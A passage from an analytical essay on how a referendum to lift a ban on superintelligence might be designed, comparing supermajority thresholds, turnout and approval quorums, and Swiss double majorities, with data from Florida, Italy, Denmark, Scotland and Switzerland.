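According to Qvortrup and Trueblood's summary, Schwartzberg objects that supermajority figures are arbitrary because the reasons for a supermajority support a whole range of rules. Someone could argue for three-fifths, two-thirds or three-quarters on the same ground that the decision is serious. A group that loses under a two-thirds rule can therefore ask why the threshold was not lower.

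Florida's results show how much the choice of threshold matters. Floridians voted on 59 constitutional amendments between 2008 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's list, all under the 60 per cent rule. The table applies other thresholds to the same votes.

| Threshold | Yes votes needed out of 60 million | Florida amendments that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Just over 30 million | 46 of 59 |
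| 55 per cent | 33 million | 40 |
| 60 per cent | 36 million | 33 |
| 64 per cent | 38.4 million | 22 |
| Two-thirds | 40 million | 16 |

Thirteen amendments won a majority but failed. A two-thirds rule would also have stopped 17 of the 33 that passed. These counts are only a guide, because campaigns choose their proposals and budgets with the threshold in mind. But the number of amendments that would pass falls steadily as the threshold rises, with no gap in the results that would make one threshold the natural choice.

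Floridians have proposed moving the threshold in both directions. One draft at Florida State University's law library would lower it to 55 per cent. *Requiring Broader Public Support For Constitutional Amendments*, a petition on file with the Florida Division of Elections, would raise it to two-thirds of everyone who votes in the election. It would also change the denominator, so a voter who skipped the question would count against the amendment.

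Qvortrup and Trueblood accept that no figure is right everywhere, but reply that a threshold can depend on the country and the question without being arbitrary. Their test is whether the rule gives every group in the society equal standing. This test can show that a particular rule is unfair, but it would not settle whether a superintelligence law should require 60 or 65 per cent.

One supermajority does have a mathematical derivation. The economists Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, wanted a threshold that would rule out cycles, in which each option loses to another. Suppose the 60 million voters have three policies to choose from: a ban, a public project and licences for private companies. They fall into three blocs of 20 million:

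- One bloc prefers the ban to the public project and the public project to licences.
- Another prefers the public project to licences and licences to the ban.
- The last prefers licences to the ban and the ban to the public project.

The ban beats the public project, the public project beats licences, and licences beat the ban, each by 40 million to 20 million. Every policy loses to another, even under a two-thirds rule. With more blocs and more policies, a cycle can occur under any threshold short of unanimity.

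Caplin and Nalebuff showed that a 64 per cent threshold removes all cycles if voters' attitudes are similar enough. Roughly, people must prefer policies closer to their own ideal, and those ideals must not cluster in separate camps.

Caplin and Nalebuff's *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) shows that nobody can overturn the average voter's favourite policy under this rule. If voters' ideal policies are spread evenly over a triangle, with one direction for how strict the safety rules are and the other for how much the state controls, the average voter's favourite lies at the triangle's centre of gravity. The voters who prefer any given rival policy all lie on one side of a straight line, and the centre lies on the other. No such line can cut off more than five-ninths of the triangle, so the rival wins at most about 56 per cent of the vote.

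If the policies differ in *n* respects, the rival's largest possible share is 1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))ⁿ. This is one half for one respect, five-ninths for two and about 58 per cent for three. It never exceeds 1 − 1/*e* (where *e* ≈ 2.718), or about 63.2 per cent, however many respects there are, so a threshold of 64 per cent is always enough.

The result has little bearing on a yes-or-no vote, such as one on whether to lift a ban, because a cycle needs at least three options. With only two, even a simple majority cannot produce one. The theorem also does not show that a policy with 64 per cent support is wise or safe. It is more relevant when a legislature chooses which policy to put to voters, or when a ballot has several options. Even then, the condition that voters are not split into separate camps may not hold, because the public could divide into one group that wants superintelligence never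 built and another that wants it soon.

### The case for supermajorities in referendums

Qvortrup and Trueblood defend special majorities only for binding referendums on constitutional questions. They argue that such votes are hard to reverse. Voters can remove a government that breaks its promises at the next election, but a referendum is not regularly repeated, and its result also binds people who were too young to vote. They think it contradictory to treat a referendum as irreversible and also say that a bare majority is enough.

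This premise fits superintelligence better than it fits most constitutional questions. Britain could apply to rejoin the European Union, but people who had lost control of a superintelligent system might be unable to reverse their decision. A country that votes to keep its ban, however, can vote again, so the premise supports a high threshold for lifting a ban but not for introducing one.

A referendum is also all-or-nothing, whereas an election can produce a coalition, or leave one party in charge of the government and another in charge of the legislature, so that the losers keep some influence. Qvortrup and Trueblood argue that a higher level of agreement gives the losing side in a referendum a reason to accept the result. How far this applies to superintelligence depends on the question put to voters. A vote to lift the ban for every developer is all-or-nothing, while a vote to approve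 one named system for two years gives opponents a chance to win later.

The most important premise, which draws on the political theorist Charles Beitz, is that political equality means equal standing in a community, and that equal votes do not always secure it. The paper gives the example of a country in which 51 per cent of people speak one language and 49 per cent another, and the larger group votes to abolish the smaller group's language rights. The result is hardly impartial, even though everyone had one vote.

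The example supports requiring a majority within each language group better than it supports a higher overall threshold. A 60 per cent rule would save the language rights in this country, but if the smaller group were only 30 per cent of the population, even a two-thirds rule would not. Requiring a majority in each group would work in both cases, and Qvortrup and Trueblood recommend rules of that kind for deeply divided societies. It is unclear who the separate groups would be in a vote on superintelligence, because a system that escaped control would threaten both sides.

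From these premises they conclude that a constitutional referendum should demonstrate the broadest possible support. They would always require a minimum turnout and add other requirements to suit the country. They also think a special majority could have made the 2016 Brexit referendum more authoritative and avoided years of political wrangling. They cite the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who called it "lunacy" that the vote required no special majority, since Leave won with the backing of 36 per cent of eligible voters.

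### The objection that votes count unequally

A no vote cancels two yes votes under a two-thirds rule, 1.5 under Florida's 60 per cent rule and about 1.2 under Montenegro's 55 per cent rule. Schwartzberg argues that this unequal weighting is an affront to citizens' dignity. In her view, a democracy should presume that its citizens' judgments have equal merit, and it fails to respect people equally when it gives one side's judgments more weight.

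In Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, a co-author of the legal scholar John McGinnis replies that every voter still has one vote under a supermajority rule. In the terms of May's theorem, the rule breaks neutrality, because it favours one option, but not anonymity, because it treats all voters alike. Its supporters therefore only owe everyone a justification for favouring that option. He justifies using the rule for constitutional provisions on the grounds that they should be of higher quality than ordinary laws, because they last longer and are harder to repeal. He also compares adopting the rule to what a person who tends to overeat does by making it harder to decide to eat.

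American courts have disagreed on the same question. Qvortrup and Trueblood, citing a 1970 law review note, report that courts struck down 60 per cent requirements for violating equal protection. But in *Gordon v. Lance* (1971) the US Supreme Court upheld a West Virginia rule that required 60 per cent of voters to approve certain local bonds and taxes, reasoning that the rule singled out no identifiable group.

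People can most clearly distinguish between favouring an option and favouring its supporters when they don't yet know which side they are on. This is another reason to set the threshold long before a vote on superintelligence.

Schwartzberg would replace supermajorities with what she calls complex majoritarianism, which includes waiting periods and repeated majority votes. The legal scholar Posner objects in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many* that these devices also favour the existing law, and that she herself accepts some bias of this kind so that people can plan their lives. He adds that clubs, companies and charities almost everywhere voluntarily choose supermajority rules. That is evidence that people find such rules useful, but people who opposed superintelligence could not leave a world that contained it the way members can leave a club when they dislike its decisions.

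Schwartzberg also allows that unequal weighting can be justified on moral or factual grounds in restricted circumstances, such as jury decisions. This exception may matter more than either reply. Many legal systems require juries to be unanimous or nearly so because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than acquitting a guilty one. The same reasoning can support a high threshold for approving superintelligence without implying that anyone's judgment is worth less.

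### Whom the rule protects

Defenders of supermajorities usually argue that they protect vulnerable minorities. Schwartzberg objects that a threshold protects any minority that is large enough, including a powerful one. Opponents of civil rights used the filibuster, which lets a minority of US senators block a bill, against laws that would have protected Black Americans. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, adds that many rules of this kind date from transitions in which departing elites wanted to protect themselves from the voters.

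Florida's 60 per cent threshold has helped some minorities but not others. An amendment against same-sex marriage passed in 2008 with 62 per cent, because gay couples and their allies were too few to block it. The 2024 amendment on abortion rights failed with 57 per cent, because opponents of abortion were numerous enough to keep the law they wanted.

In *Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg* (Bullock and Long, 2024), Schwartzberg suggested that if an Indigenous group's water rights need protection, the law can give that group a veto over decisions about its water. This is more precise than a two-thirds threshold, which would not help a group too small to assemble a third of the votes. The remedy does not transfer easily to superintelligence, because nobody can say in advance which group would suffer most, and the worst harm would reach everyone.

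A high threshold can also trap a minority that suffers under the existing law. Suppose 10 million of the 60 million voters have a disease that a banned system might cure. To lift the ban, they need just over 20 million allies under a simple majority and 30 million under a two-thirds rule. People who draft a constitution cannot know which minority they or their children will belong to, and a higher threshold makes the worst position they might be stuck in even worse. This argument assumes that a later majority could reverse any bad outcome, which may not be true of superintelligence.

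A supermajority rule for amending a ban would make its details harder to correct. The rule protects the law's wording, but the effects of that wording can change as technology does. For example, if developers learned to build equally capable systems with a tenth of the computing, the House bill's definition of advanced AI would no longer cover them, and a legislature that needed two-thirds to change the definition's computing figure might not manage it in time.

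## Turnout quorums and approval quorums

A supermajority of the votes cast can come from a small part of the public. If 9 million of the 100 million eligible voters in the running example voted and 6 million of them chose yes, the proposal to lift the ban on superintelligence would win two-thirds of the vote with the support of 6 per cent of the electorate. Few people would call that "strong public buy-in". Many referendum laws guard against such results by requiring a minimum number of voters (a turnout quorum) or of yes votes (an approval quorum).

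*What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) lists three reasons lawmakers usually give for quorums. People may not accept a result if few of them voted. An active minority may win a vote it would have lost with full turnout. And some changes, such as those affecting a country's sovereignty or an ethnic minority, may need wide agreement. A vote on superintelligence could easily attract an active minority, because people who work for AI companies or own shares in them have more to gain from a yes vote than most voters do.

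The typical turnout quorum is half of the electorate, and approval quorums commonly range from 25 to 40 per cent. Montenegro's independence vote easily met its turnout quorum, but in Italy most of the votes subject to a quorum since the mid-1990s have failed because turnout was too low.

### Italy's Article 75

Article 75 of the *Constitution of the Italian Republic* (1947, Legislationline text) lets citizens repeal a law by referendum if half a million voters or five regional councils demand a vote. The repeal passes only if "the majority of those with voting rights have voted" and a majority of the valid votes support it. Lifting a ban on superintelligence would also be a repeal, so Article 75 is a close model for the vote in the running example. However, it does not allow referendums on laws that ratify treaties, so Italians could not use it to leave a worldwide ban that their country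 had joined by treaty.

The quorum does not apply to constitutional amendments. Under Article 138, an amendment that goes to a referendum needs only a majority of the valid votes, as International IDEA's *Are referendum results binding?* shows. A referendum with low turnout can therefore change the constitution but cannot repeal an ordinary law. One explanation is that Parliament has already passed the amendment, whereas a repeal overrules Parliament.

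On 8 and 9 June 2025 Italians voted on five proposed repeals. Four concerned employment, and the fifth would have cut the period of residence that non-EU adults need before applying for citizenship from ten years to five, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship*. For a repeal to pass, about 25.7 million of Italy's roughly 51.3 million eligible voters had to vote on it. All five failed because turnout was 30.6 per cent, about 10 million voters too few. Turnout ranged from 22.7 per cent in Trentino-Alto Adige to 39.1 per cent in Tuscany, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Referendum open ballot box voting today until 11pm and tomorrow until 3pm*. With the count still in progress, yes had between 87 and 89 per cent of the vote on the four employment questions and 65 per cent on citizenship.

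Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni encouraged the public not to vote (Shelton (2025), in *Italy*). Gulf News' *Italian citizenship referendum and job protections fails because of low turnout* reports that her coalition "openly supported abstention". Meloni went into a polling station in Rome but did not cast a ballot (Africanews, *Italy's referendum on citizenship and labour laws fails due to low turnout*, 2025).

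Her tactic was an old one. *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2013) reports that low turnout defeated every repeal put to Italian voters between 1997 and 2009. Before the 2005 votes on embryo research and fertility treatment, the Vatican and Catholic bishops encouraged people to abstain, and only about a quarter of the electorate voted. The closest failure was a 1999 proposal on the electoral system, which won 91.5 per cent of the vote on a turnout of 49.6 per cent, according to a table in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010). Italians did reach the quorum in June 2011, when one of the questions concerned nuclear power.

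### Why opponents stay at home

Suppose a country copies Article 75 for its vote on superintelligence, and turnout must be above 50 million for the vote to count. If 26 million people vote to lift the ban and 25 million vote to keep it, turnout is 51 million and the ban ends. If the 25 million opponents stay at home instead, turnout is 26 million, the vote is void and the ban stays. It would be enough for one million of them to abstain, because turnout would then be exactly 50 million.

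A boycott is much easier when many people are not interested in voting. In the running example, 40 million people do not vote, whatever their reasons. Suppose that 50 million of the other 60 million want to lift the ban and 10 million want to keep it. If the 10 million stay at home, turnout is exactly 50 million, one vote short of the quorum. One-sixth of the people who would normally vote can block a change that the other five-sixths support. Under a two-thirds rule, opponents would need just over 20 million votes to block it.

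The quorum in effect counts uninterested people as opponents, although many of them have no opinion. It also makes the result hard to interpret. Nearly 70 per cent of Italy's electorate did not vote in June 2025. Some were following the government's advice and others presumably never vote, but the official figures do not separate the two groups. Meloni's party celebrated the low turnout, while the organisers said the campaign had helped to restart public debate.

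Oregon introduced a similar rule for local property taxes in 1997, requiring a turnout of at least 50 per cent until voters relaxed the rule in 2008. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a study of 1,117 measures, of which 141 failed only because of the quorum. Turnout was above 40 per cent for four-fifths of those 141. Half of the 141 would have passed if enough extra people had voted to reach the quorum, even if all of them had voted no. Those measures failed because some potential opponents did not vote.

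A boycott can also backfire. Suppose 30 million people want to keep the ban and 28 million want to lift it. If 7 million of the ban's supporters stay at home to try to void the vote, and everyone else votes, turnout is 51 million. The ban then ends by 28 million votes to 23 million, although most people with an opinion wanted to keep it. *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) found in a theoretical model that quorum rules can work against the status quo in this way. A turnout quorum meant as an extra safeguard against an unsafe system could therefore help to get the system approved.

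Boycotts also weaken the secrecy of the ballot. If opponents mostly stay at home, anyone seen at a polling station is probably a supporter. In Italy's employment votes, almost nine in ten of those who turned out voted yes. Neighbours can see who goes to vote, and officials record it. In a vote on superintelligence, an AI company that wanted the ban lifted could ask its staff whether they had voted, without asking how they voted. An employee who said no would look like an opponent of lifting it. The answer would reveal very little if both sides had good reason to vote.

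Proposals to add a quorum after a vote often ignore how the quorum would have changed the campaign. After the Brexit referendum of June 2016, in which about 72 per cent of the electorate voted, a widely circulated petition demanded a second vote and a turnout quorum of 75 per cent. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues reply that a fair comparison must consider how voters and politicians would have behaved if the rule had existed from the start. Under a 75 per cent quorum, the Remain campaign could have asked some of its supporters to stay at home.

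### How quorums affect turnout

Herrera and Mattozzi model why campaigners, as well as individual voters, respond to a turnout quorum. A campaign for change and a campaign for the existing law each decide how much to spend on getting their supporters to vote. Neither knows how many supporters it has, and every division of the public is equally likely. A campaign that spends *x* brings out a share 1 − *e*⁻ˣ of its supporters, so each extra unit of spending brings out fewer people than the last. In their worked example, victory is worth 4 units to either campaign.

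Without a quorum, each campaign spends about 0.69 units and half of its supporters vote. Expected turnout is 50 per cent, and each side wins half the time. The campaign for the existing law can therefore expect 4 × ½ − 0.69, or about 1.31 units, net of its spending.

Suppose that the law sets a turnout quorum *q*, and that the campaign for the existing law spends nothing, so none of its supporters vote. If the other side brings out half of its supporters, the change passes only if those supporters make up more than 2*q* of the public. Since every division of opinion is equally likely, the change fails with probability 2*q*, which is worth 8*q* units to the campaign for the existing law. That campaign does better by staying silent than by campaigning once 8*q* exceeds 1.31, which happens at a quorum of about 16 per cent.

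The campaign for change then spends more to make up for its opponents' silence, but Herrera and Mattozzi's results show that this is not enough to restore turnout.

| Turnout quorum | Expected turnout | Chance that the change passes |
|---|---|---|
| None, or below about 16% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 35% | 43% |
| Above about 49% | 0% | 0% |

Herrera and Mattozzi call the result at 40 per cent a "quorum paradox", because turnout would have been above 40 per cent without the quorum. A 25 per cent quorum makes the change more likely to pass, because the opposing campaign has given up trying to win a majority. The zeros in the last row depend on the unrealistic assumption that nobody votes unless a campaign persuades them to.

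The model can also be used to estimate how low a quorum must be to avoid the paradox. To get a turnout *t*, the quorum should be (2*t* + (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *t*))/4, which is always less than half of *t*. For a target turnout of 40 per cent, the quorum should be about 12 per cent. If an evenly matched campaign would bring out 60 million voters in the running example, the quorum should be no higher than about 21 million, well under half of what Article 75 would require. The formula depends on the example's assumption about how spending produces votes, so lawmakers should give more weight to the general advice to set a low quorum than to the exact figure.

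Evidence from real referendums fits the prediction that turnout quorums reduce turnout. *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2008) analysed all the referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in countries that now belong to the European Union, and found that a turnout quorum increased abstention by more than ten percentage points. *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2013) summarises this research, reporting a largest estimate of 14 points for turnout quorums and no such effect for approval quorums.

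These data are limited because countries choose their own rules, and a country that adopts a quorum may differ from its neighbours in other ways that affect turnout. Official results also do not show what non-voters wanted. To avoid both problems, Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues ran an experiment in which they assigned the preferences and the rules themselves.

In one experiment, 144 students at the University of Heidelberg took part in 48 rounds of voting in groups of nine. In each round, the computer assigned every student to the side that wanted change or the side that wanted to keep the existing law. Students then stated the most they would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points. The computer drew a random cost in the same range, and a student voted if the cost was no higher than that amount. Everyone on the winning side earned 600 points. Some rounds had no quorum. In others, change could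 pass only if at least four students voted, and in the rest, only if at least three voted for it.

A student who preferred the existing law could hurt her own side by voting under the turnout quorum. Suppose two others were voting for change and one for the existing law. If she abstained, turnout would be three, short of the quorum, and the existing law would survive. If she voted, turnout would reach four, the vote would tie at two each, and chance would decide.

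The students' average chance of voting was 53.8 per cent without a quorum, 47.0 per cent with the approval quorum and 39.9 per cent with the turnout quorum. The fall came from those who preferred the existing law. When these students expected to be in a clear majority, the share who refused to pay anything to vote, which the researchers treat as a boycott, was 2.4 per cent without a quorum, 25.2 per cent with the approval quorum and 59.4 per cent with the turnout quorum. Across all the conditions, the turnout quorum raised the boycott rate among opponents of change by 57 to 70 percentage points, and the approval quorum raised it by 17 to 23.

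Most real voters do not vote only to affect the result. In a second experiment, with 216 students, Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues represented a sense of civic duty by paying people a little for voting, whichever side won. About one student in four would therefore gain from voting even if their vote could not affect the result. With this payment, boycotts increased only under the turnout quorum.

The second experiment also tested a rejection quorum, under which the existing law survives if enough people vote against change, even if more vote for it. The threshold was four no votes out of nine. The researchers used the students' choices to calculate the chance that the existing law would survive.

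| Students who prefer the existing law | No quorum | Turnout quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | 89% | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| 5 of 9 | 66% | 61% | 70% | 81% |
| 4 of 9 | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
| 3 of 9 | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

In every row, the turnout quorum made the option fewer students preferred more likely to win, whether that was keeping the existing law or changing it. The approval quorum raised the existing law's chances by four percentage points in each row. The rejection quorum raised them by 7 to 18 points, and it made the existing law's supporters more likely to vote when they expected to be in the minority.

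Nine students who cannot talk to one another are a poor model of a national electorate. A single vote often matters among nine voters but almost never among 60 million, so real voters have little reason to make this calculation themselves. But they do listen to party leaders and bishops, who can make it for them. The experiments are probably better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a national referendum.

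### Approval quorums in Denmark and Scotland

An approval quorum removes the simplest reason for a boycott. In the running example, a 40 per cent quorum requires 40 million yes votes at any turnout. If 41 million people vote to lift the ban, it ends whether its 19 million supporters vote or stay at home. The share of votes that the yes side needs still depends heavily on turnout.

| Turnout | Yes votes needed | Share of the votes cast |
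|---|---|---|
| 45 million | 40 million | 89% |
| 50 million | 40 million | 80% |
| 60 million | 40 million | 67% |
| 70 million | 40 million | 57% |
| 90 million | Just over 45 million | Just over 50% |

Denmark has a 40 per cent approval quorum for constitutional amendments (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko 2023, *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*). The threshold used to be 45 per cent. In 1939 about 92 per cent of voters supported a new constitution that would have changed the upper house of parliament, but they made up only about 44.5 per cent of the electorate, so the proposal failed. In 1953 Danes approved their present constitution, which contains the lower threshold, with the support of just under 46 per cent of the electorate.

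Turnout in 1939 was below one half, and very few people voted no. Under an approval quorum, opponents gain nothing by staying at home, but they have little reason to vote if they expect the yes side to fall short. The students in the first experiment who refused to pay under this rule may have reasoned the same way. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues also cite reports of mass abstention in real referendums with approval quorums.

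Scotland's vote in March 1979 is a better-known failure. The British Parliament had passed an Act to create a Scottish assembly, subject to a referendum. While debating the bill, MPs had added a condition that ministers must ask Parliament to repeal the Act unless 40 per cent of the electorate voted yes. The yes side won 51.6 per cent of the vote on a turnout of about 64 per cent, so 32.9 per cent of the electorate voted yes. At that turnout, the yes side would have needed nearly 63 per cent of the vote to meet the condition. Parliament repealed the Act later that year.

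Many supporters of the assembly felt cheated, because they had won the vote but did not get an assembly. The 1997 referendum on a Scottish parliament required only a simple majority, but its result would also have met the 1979 threshold. On a turnout of about 60 per cent, 74 per cent voted in favour, which was about 45 per cent of the electorate. The 18-year delay was a real loss for people who had wanted the assembly, but it also gave the country time to reach much wider agreement.

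An approval quorum also depends on an accurate electoral register. If the register includes people who have died or are registered twice, the yes side needs more votes to reach 40 per cent of it. In the running example, 2 million such names would raise the requirement from 40 million votes to 40.8 million. A supermajority of the votes cast does not have this problem. A law on superintelligence would need to specify which list officials use to calculate the threshold, and as of what date, or the losing side could dispute the denominator after the count.

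### Maniquet and Morelli's argument

The economists François Maniquet and Massimo Morelli make the strongest theoretical case for approval quorums. In their model, people know roughly how opinion divides but not how many others will vote. Voting is no burden, and people care only about the result.

Under an approval quorum, a no vote can change the result only by taking away the yes side's lead when that side has enough votes to meet the quorum and is just ahead. A no vote can never help the yes side, so opponents cannot hurt their own side by voting. The same is true of supporters, so everyone does best by voting honestly.

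Under a turnout quorum, a no vote can defeat a proposal by denying it a majority, or help it pass by bringing turnout up to the quorum. Maniquet and Morelli prove that the second is more likely, even if people expect turnout to reach the quorum. Opponents therefore have a reason to abstain, and turnout no longer shows how many people have an opinion.

Maniquet and Morelli then ask which rule a lawmaker should choose. One lawmaker might want to change the law only if enough people support the change, and another only if enough people have a clear opinion either way. Suppose 30 per cent of the public have a clear opinion and 99 per cent of those want change. This satisfies a lawmaker who requires support from 25 per cent of the public, but not one who requires half of the public to have a clear opinion. They show that an approval quorum serves even the second lawmaker better than a turnout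 quorum, because a turnout quorum encourages people with clear opinions to hide them.

The conclusion assumes that voting is no burden. Vorobyev and colleagues add a burden, such as the time that voting takes, and find much less difference between the two rules. With quorums of equal size, the outcomes in which all opponents abstain are identical under both rules. When some opponents vote, the differences in turnout and results are small. A voter who expects the yes side to miss an approval quorum would waste time by voting, even if a no vote could do no harm. Herrera and Mattozzi also found that their conclusions about campaign spending apply to approval quorums.

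Vorobyev and colleagues suggest that the best rule for voters' welfare is often an approval quorum close to half of the electorate, or no quorum at all. But their measure of welfare, like Rae and Taylor's argument for simple majority, treats both sides' disappointment as equally bad, which is doubtful for superintelligence.

Approval quorums did not measurably reduce turnout in the European referendums, which supports Maniquet and Morelli at least on turnout, as does the second experiment. Under an approval quorum, unlike a turnout quorum, leaders cannot defeat a proposal that has 40 million yes votes by telling their followers to stay at home, though they may save money by not campaigning.

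### The Venice Commission's advice

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommended against both kinds of quorum in its *Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2007). It objected to turnout quorums because they treat abstentions as no votes, and to approval quorums because a proposal could win a majority and still fail, which would create a difficult political situation. A proposal failed this way in Scotland in 1979.

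The objection to turnout quorums is more serious, because opponents of any proposal can abstain and so add the uninterested to their own numbers, a distortion no campaign can avoid. The objection to approval quorums is that a majority can lose, but this is equally true of a 60 per cent or two-thirds rule. Florida's supporters of abortion rights lost that way. Anyone who accepts a supermajority for superintelligence has already accepted that risk.

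An approval quorum also gives abstaining the same effect as voting no, in that neither adds to the 40 million. Whether this is unfair depends on what is being voted on. For an ordinary law, there is no obvious reason to count a person who stays at home towards either side. But one of the main arguments for banning superintelligence by default is that people need the consent of those they would put at risk. On that view, abstaining is not consenting, so the yes side should need 40 million people who actually agreed. Someone who thinks a ban wrongly restricts freedom could apply the same reasoning in reverse and ask for 40 million votes in favour of a ban before a country imposes one.

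Herrera and Mattozzi suggest that lawmakers who want to protect existing law from a small, committed group could instead make it harder to call a referendum, for instance by requiring more signatures. Opponents could not then win by staying at home. Meeting the higher requirement would show that many people wanted a vote on superintelligence, but it would not ensure that many of them voted.

### What a quorum would show about superintelligence

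Turnout is a good measure of whether a public has taken up a question only while nobody benefits from reducing it. If 80 million of 100 million eligible voters took part in a vote on superintelligence, nobody could claim that the public had ignored the issue. But once the law makes the result depend on turnout, the side that prefers the existing law can gain by discouraging people from thinking about the question at all.

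An approval quorum is the better choice. It guarantees that at least 40 per cent of the electorate took part in any vote that lifts the ban, without rewarding boycotts. The government could still publish the turnout for people to consider when judging the result. However, the reason for a failed vote can be unclear. If 32 million people vote yes and 10 million vote no, the ban stays, but the result could mean that the public was wary of superintelligence or that it had not paid attention.

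An approval quorum of 40 per cent would also be demanding. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey suggested that, at best, about 50 per cent of American adults might support superintelligence after a scientific consensus on safety, and 30 per cent would oppose it. If the 100 million voters in the running example divided in this way, four in five of the 50 million supporters would have to vote. If the rule were instead that more than half the electorate must vote, and all the opponents stayed at home, turnout would be one vote short even if every supporter voted. The result would then count only if some of the 20 million people with no settled opinion also voted.

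The effects are different if the vote is about introducing a ban, as it would be in a country that has none. Companies that wanted to continue development would then benefit from a low turnout. Under a turnout quorum, they could spend nothing on persuading the public and hope that most people did not vote. An approval quorum would require 40 million votes for the ban, but 64 per cent of adults in the same survey were not in favour of developing superhuman AI at present. If the same share of the electorate held that view and all of them supported a ban, about five in eight of them would have to vote to meet the quorum.

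A rejection quorum would do most to get people who oppose lifting the ban to vote. If the law kept the ban whenever 25 million people voted against lifting it, opponents would have a clear target and could reach it only by voting. The ban would stay even if 35 million people voted to lift it and 25 million voted against, and everyone could see how many had objected. But a low turnout could still lift the ban, for example by 6 million votes to 3 million. A country would therefore also need an approval quorum, so that lifting the ban required 40 million yes votes and fewer than 25 million no votes.

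## Majorities of people and of regions

An approval quorum sets how many voters must support a proposal, but not where they must live. Suppose the country in the running example has 20 regions, each casting 3 million votes. Nine of them back lifting the ban on superintelligence by 2.8 million votes to 200,000, and the other eleven oppose it by 1.6 million to 1.4 million. The yes side has 40.6 million votes, enough for a two-thirds supermajority and a 40 per cent approval quorum, yet most regions voted no. Under a double majority the ban would stay, because a proposal must win both the national vote and more than half of the regions.

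### People and cantons in Switzerland

In Switzerland, a federation of 26 cantons, ordinary laws and some treaties need only a majority of voters, according to *Popular majority and majority of the cantons* on the official guide ch.ch. Changes to the constitution and certain important treaties also need a majority of the cantons. Citizens can use a federal initiative only to change the constitution, so every initiative, including those on nuclear power and gene technology, needs both majorities. A Swiss initiative to ban superintelligence would need both to come into force, and so would any later proposal to lift the ban.

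Swiss officials first add up the votes of the whole country. They then count each canton as a yes if a majority of its voters said yes. Article 142 of the *Federal Constitution of the Swiss Confederation* gives half a vote each to six cantons: Obwalden, Nidwalden, Basel-Stadt, Basel-Landschaft, Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden. The other 20 have one vote each. A proposal needs at least 12 of the 23 cantonal votes.

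A tie of 11.5 to 11.5 in the cantonal vote counts as a defeat. On 14 June 2026 the Swiss voted on an initiative to keep the population below 10 million until 2050. SRF's *Initiative «Keine 10-Mio-Schweiz» scheitert am Ständemehr* reported that day that the initiative could no longer pass once 11.5 cantonal votes had gone against it. SRF also projected that it would lose the popular vote, with 55 per cent against.

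The cantons can block a change, but a majority of them is never enough on its own to pass one, according to SWI swissinfo.ch. In September 2020, an amendment to the Hunting Act won a majority in 15 of the 26 cantons but failed with 48.1 per cent of the national vote, according to the federal statistics office, the Bundesamt für Statistik.

### When the two counts disagree

On 29 November 2020 the Swiss voted on the Responsible Business Initiative, which would have tightened companies' liability for breaches of human rights and environmental standards abroad. It won 50.7 per cent of the popular vote but failed because the cantonal vote was 14.5 to 8.5 against (Schaub 2024, *Qualifiziertes Ständemehr bei Doppelmehr-Abstimmungen*).

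Support was concentrated in the French-speaking west and the large German-speaking cities, according to Strasser's *Konzernverantwortung* (2022). It reached 69 per cent in the canton of Jura and 75 per cent in the city of Bern, compared with 32 per cent in Schwyz and Nidwalden in central Switzerland. Opponents ran a short, intense campaign focused on the smaller cantons that matter for the cantonal count.

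The initiative was only the tenth proposal since 1848 to win a majority of voters but not of cantons. The first, on weights and measures in 1866, won 50.4 per cent of the vote but lost the cantons by 12.5 to 9.5. Qvortrup and Trueblood count nine cases in 413 referendums between 1866 and 2015. Of those referendums, 228 ended in defeat, about one in 25 of them because of the cantons alone. More often the two counts agree, as they did on 29 November 2026, when 55.2 per cent of voters and 24 of the 26 cantons rejected a rise in value-added tax to pay for pensions, according to cash's *AHV-Zusatzfinanzierung wird Volk und Ständen abgelehnt*.

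The rule has probably affected proposals beyond the ten cases, because politicians who expect to lose the cantons can drop or weaken a proposal before the vote. Blick's *Ständerat will Ständemehr beim EU-Deal!* gives a rule of thumb that winning the cantons takes about 55 per cent of the national vote.

The cantonal count also gives voters very unequal weight. The Swiss Green Party calculated that a no vote in Appenzell Innerrhoden, the smallest canton, counted as much as 11 no votes in Zurich, the largest, in 1848 and 44 by 2020, because the cities had grown much faster than the countryside. According to the Bundesamt für Statistik's *Politischer Atlas der Schweiz*, Appenzell Innerrhoden cast 4,943 votes on the 2020 initiative, 65 per cent of them against, which gave the no side half a cantonal vote. Vaud cast 213,130 votes, 60 per cent in favour, which gave the yes side one cantonal vote.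 An Innerrhoden voter therefore had about 22 times the weight of a Vaud voter.

The day after the 2020 vote, the Greens proposed that the cantons should need a two-thirds majority, or 15.5 of the 23 votes, to overrule a popular majority. The initiative would have passed under that rule. The National Council, the larger house of parliament, rejected the change in June 2022 by 105 votes to 77. Opponents argued that every canton should have the same weight in a federation, that small cantons still needed protection, and that ten blocked proposals in more than 170 years did not justify reform.

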